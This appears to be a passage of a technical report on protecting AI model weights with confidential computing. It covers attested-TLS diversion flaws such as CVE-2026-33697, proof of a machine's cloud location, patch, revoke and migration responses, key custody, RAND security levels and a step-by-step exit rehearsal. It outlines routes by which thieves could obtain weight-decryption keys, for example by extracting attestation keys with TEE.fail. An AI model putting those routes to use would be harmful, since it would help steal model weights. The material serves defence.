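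In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven such bindings with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. None prevented diversion when the machine attested during the handshake, the exchange that opens a connection.

| What the evidence includes | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp |
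| A separate attestation nonce | No product named |
| An early exporter, a value derived from the start of the connection | No product named |
| The server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
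| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An IETF draft on attested TLS |

The common problem is that the evidence arrives before the server has proved its identity, so the evidence can't cover the final secret that encrypts data such as a model's decryption key.

CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697* describes the flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX, so switching chipmakers would not have avoided it. The attacker must first obtain the connection's private key, which should stay inside the VM. This makes the attack harder, but attested TLS is supposed to protect the client even if other parts of the system fail.

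The vendors have largely accepted the finding. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) records that Edgeless Systems published a high-severity advisory in July 2026 and that its authors withdrew the IETF draft the same month. Cocos AI published two more advisories in August, both rated critical, and Privasys published five in September.

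Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the problem concerns one way of binding attestation to a connection and does not mean confidential computing is broken. Anjuna sells a competing design, but the technical point is sound. One alternative, used by AWS and Azure, is to encrypt a released key to a key held inside the attested machine, so that no one else can use a diverted reply.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another fix, in which the evidence covers the temporary key that the server creates for each connection. The client sends its data only after the check succeeds. Their prototype needs no changes to the application and handled small requests in less than half the time of a design with two nested encrypted connections.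 They tested the server only on confidential VMs from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon, so its performance with TDX or SEV-SNP is unknown.

### Where the machine is

*Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) points out that a diverted connection can end anywhere in the world. Even without diversion, a portable attestation result can make it harder to notice that a chip's report doesn't show where the chip is. A token from Azure's or Amazon's own service at least implies that the machine belongs to that cloud. A common format can reduce the same evidence to a statement that the machine has a genuine TDX processor and approved firmware, which could also be true of a server in someone's house.

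The Ritual essay notes, for example, that Google publishes the firmware files for its confidential VMs, so anyone with a TDX server can start a VM with the same firmware and obtain a report with the expected measurements. Using the TEE.fail attack, the server's owner could also extract its attestation keys. If the developer's policy accepts every genuine TDX processor, a thief can request the key to the model weights from a machine at home, so data-centre guards provide no protection.

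Proof of Cloud is a general name for ways to close this gap. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) defines it as cryptographic proof that a confidential workload is running on hardware within a known provider's infrastructure. The simplest version already works on Google Cloud. The certificate behind a TDX report contains a number unique to the processor, and Google publishes a registry of the processors it runs, with the region of each. The report also contains a hash that identifies the customer's project, zone and VM. A thief who has extracted keys from a server at home fails the check, because the number in that server's Intel-signed certificate is not in Google's registry.

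In August 2026 Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, added this check to its verification software. Flashbots would prefer Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, because any hosting company could adopt it. Under that scheme, the hosting company signs a statement that a machine with a particular identity belongs to its fleet, and the verifier checks that this identity matches the one in the TDX report. When the Ritual essay appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar for SEV-SNP.

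A research design called Data Center Execution Assurance combines the chipmaker's root of trust with a TPM that the cloud has certified, and compares what the two recorded. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that it can also check the hypervisor, which Intel's scheme leaves out, but is harder to integrate. *Proof of Cloud* describes a prototype on Google's TDX servers. The design needs registers that record what loads after launch, so it does not yet work with SEV-SNP.

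Members of Proof of Cloud, an industry alliance, verify machines in person and list them in a registry. The alliance's first ceremony covered five machines at two hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb, according to its member zkVerify (2025). Verifying every processor by hand would be impractical for a large cloud.

All these methods depend on the provider or the witnesses to keep accurate records. A dishonest data centre could remove a server after endorsing it, and the server would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or someone updated the list. Proof of location shows the developer which company physically controls the machine. This is valuable if the developer trusts the physical security of Google's buildings but not its software, and nearly useless if the developer thinks Google itself might attack the hardware. Apple's ledger of Google's servers serves a similar purpose,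 but an outside company keeps the records.

### Patch, revoke or move

The right response to a break depends on whether a fix exists and which other platforms share the flaw. Each response also needs preparation, most of which has to be done before an emergency.

| Response | Useful when | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and re-attest | New firmware fixes the flaw | A key policy that checks security versions, and a way to restart running machines |
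| Revoke the platform | No fix exists, or the fix is late | Separate release rules for each platform, and a key service that still works |
| Move | Another platform doesn't share the flaw | Encrypted weights, a copy of their key, a tested policy and reserved GPUs at the destination |

Patching can fix firmware flaws such as those of August 2026. The cloud provider installs the update, the developer raises the minimum version in the key policy, and each machine has to attest again. For an AMD flaw in 2025, Google Cloud published the exact minimum versions that customers should find in their reports. For the August flaws, Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) listed 1.5.25 as the fixed version of Intel's TDX module. A developer can't set these minimum versions in a policy that requires only an "affirming" result. Changing the policy doesn't affect a VM that already holds the key,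 so the developer needs a list of running machines and enough spare capacity to restart them.

No patch exists for TEE.fail. Intel and AMD consider the attack out of scope, so they probably won't mark the affected processors as untrustworthy. The attack also has no CVE number, the standard identifier for a security flaw, so software that monitors vulnerability lists may miss it. Developers have to decide for themselves which machines, if any, should stop receiving keys.

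Refusing every TDX and SEV-SNP processor would leave almost nowhere to run the model. A narrower response is to revoke machines outside known data centres, or to accept only listed CPUs, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. Accepting only listed CPUs requires a stable set of machines and evidence that identifies the chip, and AWS's SEV-SNP reports don't identify it. Intel's endorsement scheme makes it easier to revoke a single machine, because a factory reset gives the processor a new identity and invalidates the old endorsement.

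A developer can revoke a platform quickly if the platform has its own release rule and the developer controls the key service. If the key may have leaked, the developer should also encrypt the weights under a new key and delete the old copies. This stops a thief who has the old key but hasn't yet copied the encrypted weights.

Moving to another vendor's hardware takes the most preparation and protects against the fewest kinds of attack. It would help with a flaw like Fabricked if Google's TDX machines were ready when the developer learned that Azure's AMD machines were unsafe. A move between Intel and AMD would not help against TEE.fail unless the new site had better physical security. A hasty move can make things worse if the developer loosens the key policy to get the model running.

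All three responses also start late, because researchers normally give vendors time before they publish. Intel learned of TEE.fail in April 2025, and the public learned of it in October. More than five months passed between the first private report of the Cocos AI vulnerability and its public CVE. A thief who found either flaw independently could have used it during those months, and no patch, revocation or move can retrieve a stolen copy of the weights.

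## Decisions about where model weights may be held

Owners who can move valuable model weights can more easily survive an outage, refuse a price rise or leave a platform with a serious flaw, but each fallback machine they approve increases the risk of theft. Before deciding which machines to approve, they have to separate four powers that a single cloud contract often bundles.

### Four powers over the weights

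| Power | What it allows | Who has it when a developer uses a cloud's own services |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the master key | Decrypting the data keys, and so the weights | The cloud's key service |
| Choosing the verifier | Deciding whose signature counts as proof about a machine | Mostly the cloud |
| Listing approved platforms | Adding a machine that may receive the key | The developer's administrators, using the cloud's software |
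| Revoking access | Stopping further releases of the key | The developer, and the cloud if it suspends the account |

Three of these powers can each expose the weights to someone who also has the encrypted file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, explains why this is true of the approved list. When a key service guards the key, a thief only needs permission in the service's policy. In the paper's example, the TEE works as intended, but an attacker takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key policy to gain access.

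The paper compares three places to put the key service. The cloud's own service is the most convenient, but the cloud company could bypass the policy. A service on the owner's machines avoids that risk, but the owner has to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and validate attestation correctly. The paper's claim that this option eliminates the risk of malicious policy edits seems too strong, since an attacker could also compromise the owner's administrators. The third option is to run the key service inside the same TEE as the model, so that the key never leaves the TEE. This is hard to build because many TEEs have no persistent storage for a key.

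For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This gives a thief less time to request the key, but an emergency move has to wait until someone switches the service on.

### One model on several kinds of accelerator

In a 2026 announcement about Google and Broadcom, Anthropic said it trains and runs Claude on AWS Trainium (Amazon's AI chip), Google TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's October share prospectus adds AMD GPUs to the list. The article also describes software that assigns workloads to different chips and clouds.

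AMD said in July 2026 that Anthropic was already using its MI355X GPUs and would start deploying Helios racks in the first half of 2027.

Suppose Anthropic released its weights only to machines whose CPU and accelerator both produce reports signed by a chipmaker that does not run the machine. Most of its hardware would fail:

| Hardware | Would it meet the rule? |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU | Yes, in confidential mode beside a TDX or SEV-SNP VM |
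| AWS Trainium | No, because Amazon's hypervisor signs the attestation |
| Google TPU | No, because Google designs and operates it |
| AMD MI355X | Probably not, since AMD describes no GPU TEE for the related MI350P |
| AMD MI455X, in Helios | Not yet, because no public verifier covers it |

In the 2025 paper's design for accelerators without a TEE, the owner treats the whole VM as the TEE and attaches the accelerator to it. The paper warns that this is "not airtight", because data travel unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator, and a full operating system gives attackers more to target. The paper sets out principles and does not describe Anthropic's production system. Anthropic does not appear to have published which protections it uses for Claude on each platform, or who holds the keys.

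Who could decrypt Claude's weights therefore depends partly on undisclosed arrangements. If Anthropic kept its master keys in a cloud's key service, its own paper implies that the cloud company could use them. If Anthropic held the keys itself, Amazon and Google would still control the hardware and the attestation evidence for their own chips. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, argues that a competent espionage team at Amazon, Microsoft or Google could extract weights from an inference machine if it had unlimited physical access. The post is not evidence that any team has done so. Confidential GPUs would not fully prevent such extraction, given attacks such as TEE.fail.

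According to Forlini, the prospectus warns of a commercial risk because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic and could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic has responded with a plan to lease its own data centres. Its competitors would not run these sites, but other companies would, so Anthropic would need to decide how far to trust those companies.

Using several platforms makes the service more resilient. If the verifier for one platform fails, machines that already hold the weights continue to serve requests, and Anthropic can start new machines on another platform if it has spare capacity there. The same is true if a supplier withdraws. The exception is an outage at NVIDIA's attestation service, which could affect several clouds at once.

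Confidentiality still depends on the weakest platform. Separate master keys limit the damage somewhat, because Anthropic could revoke one platform's key without interrupting the others. However, a thief who had already decrypted the model on that platform would still have all of it.

### Weights in a customer's data centre

Some customers will not send their data to a public cloud, so the developer has to send the model to them. Google does this through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that it manages on customers' premises, including air-gapped sites with no outside connection. Kumar announced in *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum* that the service would run Google's Gemini models on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. In 2026, Buck reported in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that this deployment option had reached preview.

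Both announcements promise to protect the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, but neither explains who holds the keys to Gemini's weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a general design for such cases, in which the model's owner supplies a hardened VM image and an encrypted model, and the customer starts the image on approved hardware. The key is then released after the usual attestation, so the owner could hold all four powers even though the customer controls the machines.

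NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that running a model as a confidential workload protects its weights from an administrator who tries to read the VM's memory or copy the model from disk. It excludes physical attacks, side channels and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Physical attacks are a more serious risk on a customer's premises than in a public cloud, because the customer owns the building and can work on the server undisturbed. A developer should therefore place weights there only if it trusts the customer not to attack the hardware or could tolerate having them stolen.

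The customer also takes a risk, because NVIDIA's threat model excludes malicious images supplied by the model's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting both sides inspect the source code and build the image themselves. If the two builds match exactly, the customer knows that the image contains no hidden code for copying its data.

An air-gapped site makes revocation difficult. The site can't reach a key service in the developer's offices, so the customer needs one on the premises. The developer could give that service a lease, and the service would stop releasing the key when the lease expired. With a 30-day lease, the customer could keep starting machines for up to 30 days after losing contact with the developer, but the site could also keep releasing the key for up to 30 days after the developer learned of a flaw. A shorter lease would speed up revocation but reduce how long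 the site could keep starting machines without a renewal. The lease only works while the TEE enforces it, and it does not remove weights from a machine that has already loaded them.

A second Blackwell system in another building could meet the same rule if the developer added it to the approved list. An AMD system could not yet do so. If the developer withdrew its service, the customer would have no weights to move, because it never had a usable copy.

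Developers may want this arrangement for their most capable models. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) reports that, at a June 2026 conference, Anthropic's Jason Clinton described confidential computing as a way to give trusted organisations models for cyber defence without leaking the models to adversaries. The weights of such a model would be unusually attractive to a state, so choosing the right customer and physically securing the site would matter at least as much as attestation.

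### A regulated firm that must be able to leave

Suppose a bank fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records, runs it on Azure, and has to show its regulator that it can leave. The base model is public, but the fine-tuned weights may reveal information about the bank's customers.

The bank must possess the weights to have any exit, but many firms use a model that someone else hosts. For example, the AI developer Cohere sells a confidential service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* says the service aims to stop everyone involved, including Cohere, from reading a customer's prompts and responses. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says it uses Intel Trust Authority as its verifier. The service could give a customer a lot of privacy, but that does not include the right to move the model to another host.

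If the bank keeps its master key in Azure's key service, its own key administrators can decrypt the weights, and Microsoft might be able to as well. If the bank runs an outside key broker, it holds the key and the approved list, and can choose the verifier. In both cases, spare machines that have already loaded the model could keep the bank running through a short verifier outage, but the bank needs a verifier that doesn't depend on Azure to withstand a withdrawal by Microsoft.

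Whether a second cloud qualifies depends on how the bank words its rule. A rule that requires SEV-SNP would reject Google's H100 machines, which use TDX. The bank could instead require the approved image, a GPU in confidential mode and a CPU report signed by a company other than the cloud provider. Google's H100 machines can meet that rule, but its G4 machines can't.

This gives the bank a way to leave Microsoft, but not NVIDIA. At the same conference, Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi warned that an organisation can own its models, keys and cryptographic software and still depend on others for chips. The bank should tell its regulator which supplier it can replace, since saying only that it can leave its cloud could easily suggest more independence than the bank has.

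### What RAND recommends

RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed a scale for deciding how much protection weights need. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft could be dangerous, and cover attackers up to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, when it is available, subject to three conditions. Current products fall short of them:

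| RAND's condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The TEE protects against physical attacks | Intel and AMD treat attacks such as TEE.fail as out of scope |
| The TEE generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights | A cloud key service or ordinary outside broker does not meet this |
| Auditors check the code in advance, and someone signs it | The owner can arrange this for its own software, but some cloud and GPU firmware is closed |

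RAND's condition on keys also makes moving harder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that it effectively requires a key service inside the TEE, so the owner can't simply export the key to another cloud. The old TEE could instead verify the new one through attestation and encrypt the key directly to it. The key would never appear unencrypted outside a TEE, but it would leave the one that generated it, which RAND's condition may not allow.

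A later RAND report extends the scale to research ideas and contrasts them with weights, which a developer can "centralize" and secure. A developer that keeps usable copies on several platforms loses some of this advantage.

Anthropic has adopted parts of RAND's approach. When it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, a less demanding target than SL4. Two people must authorise access to weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At an illustrative limit of 10 Mbit/s, copying 1 TB would take more than nine days. Such a limit would slow an emergency move just as much, so the developer should place encrypted copies at the standby site in advance.

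Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, went further in version 3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that security must now cover insider threats. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights even from chief executives, and refers to SL4. This recommendation is weaker than a unilateral commitment to meet SL4, and neither would on its own require confidential computing on every chip that runs Claude. Anthropic issued version 3.2 of the policy on 29 April 2026.

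### Equal guarantees or tiers

An owner can require equal guarantees on every platform. This rule is easy to explain and audit, and it prevents weaker platforms from being approved for convenience. But it also limits supply. The developer with 1 TB of weights would have two large clouds to choose from, and Anthropic could not use Trainium or TPUs for any model under the rule. That would be a drastic restriction for a company that, according to Forlini, has committed at least $542 billion to future computing.

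The alternative is to set tiers according to the value of the weights. A simple version might look like this:

| Weights | Minimum protection | Where they could run |
|---|---|---|
| Public | None | Anywhere |
| Private, but fairly cheap to replace | The cloud's own attestation, with two people approving policy changes | AWS under Nitro or Google's G4, for example |
| Expensive to lose, or trained on sensitive records | Hardware-signed CPU and GPU reports, checked by the owner's verifier | H100s on Azure or Google |
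| Dangerous if stolen | RAND's three conditions and tight physical security | No standard cloud product known to qualify |

Tiers are more practical for an owner with several models. They help much less when a developer wants to run one flagship model everywhere, because the same weights need the same tier wherever they are held. A developer can put its older or smaller models on platforms with weaker security, but a compressed version of the flagship that keeps most of its abilities should stay in the flagship's tier.

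The value of weights also changes. In June 2026, Clinton personally estimated that an open-weight model would have advanced autonomous hacking abilities within about seven to ten months. Once anyone can download a comparable model, stealing a private one brings less advantage, so a developer might move it down a tier. The bank can't rely on this, because its customers' records do not become public when better models appear.

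Platforms in the same tier should still provide equal guarantees. An owner who needs more capacity in an emergency can then use any platform already approved for that tier, and has no reason to lower the standard while the service is down.

### An exit rehearsal for 1 TB

Suppose the developer's 1 TB consists of 20 models of 50 GB each. Each model fits on a single 80 GB H100 and has its own data key. A master key in Azure's key service protects all the data keys. The developer wants to be able to leave Azure for Google Cloud and release keys through its own broker, which runs outside both clouds. A rehearsal can prepare all 20 models but switch only one, so the others keep working on Azure.

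1. **Build the second image.** The developer builds the inference server for Google's TDX machines, with the right kernel settings and NVIDIA driver, and removes debugging and login tools. A second team builds it separately and compares the result. The image contains no keys or weights.
2. **Collect the reference values.** The developer calculates the expected measurements from the build, obtains Google's values for the firmware, and checks that NVIDIA has published manifests for the driver and GPU firmware. It then starts the image without any weights and compares the actual evidence. Copying values from the running machine without this comparison could approve a machine that someone has already altered.
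3. **Write the policy.** The broker should require the approved image, debugging off, a minimum TDX security version and a GPU in confidential mode. Two people approve the policy, because anyone who can change it alone can give themselves the weights. The rule for Google stays switched off for now.
4. **Wrap the keys.** While Azure is still working, an approved machine there obtains the 20 data keys and encrypts them to the broker's public key. The developer copies the encrypted models to Google.
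5. **Test the release.** The developer switches on the rule for a dummy key and tries to obtain it with a debug image, a slightly altered image and a GPU outside confidential mode. All three attempts must fail, and the correct image must succeed. The developer then allows the release of one real key, loads that model, and compares its answers with those from Azure. It repeats the test with all connections to Azure blocked, which should reveal any remaining dependence on the old cloud. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* notes that the size of weights makes secure loading harder, so the developer should time the whole process and not just the key release.
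6. **Revoke the old site.** For the test model, the developer removes permission to release the key on Azure and stops the machines that already hold it. It then starts a previously approved Azure image and confirms that it can no longer get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers can bring back a retired image with a known flaw if its permission remains. The developer also encrypts the model under a new data key, gives that key only to the broker, and deletes the old encrypted copies.

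Azure's backups may keep the old files for some time, so the developer should record when the backups expire and treat revocation as incomplete until then. If the developer plans to keep using Azure for now, it should switch off the broker's rule for Google after the rehearsal and restore the test model's access on Azure under the new key.

The developer should repeat the test release after each change to the image, driver or firmware. Someone who did not build the system should carry out the rehearsal from the written instructions, since the people who built it may be unavailable when the developer has to leave.
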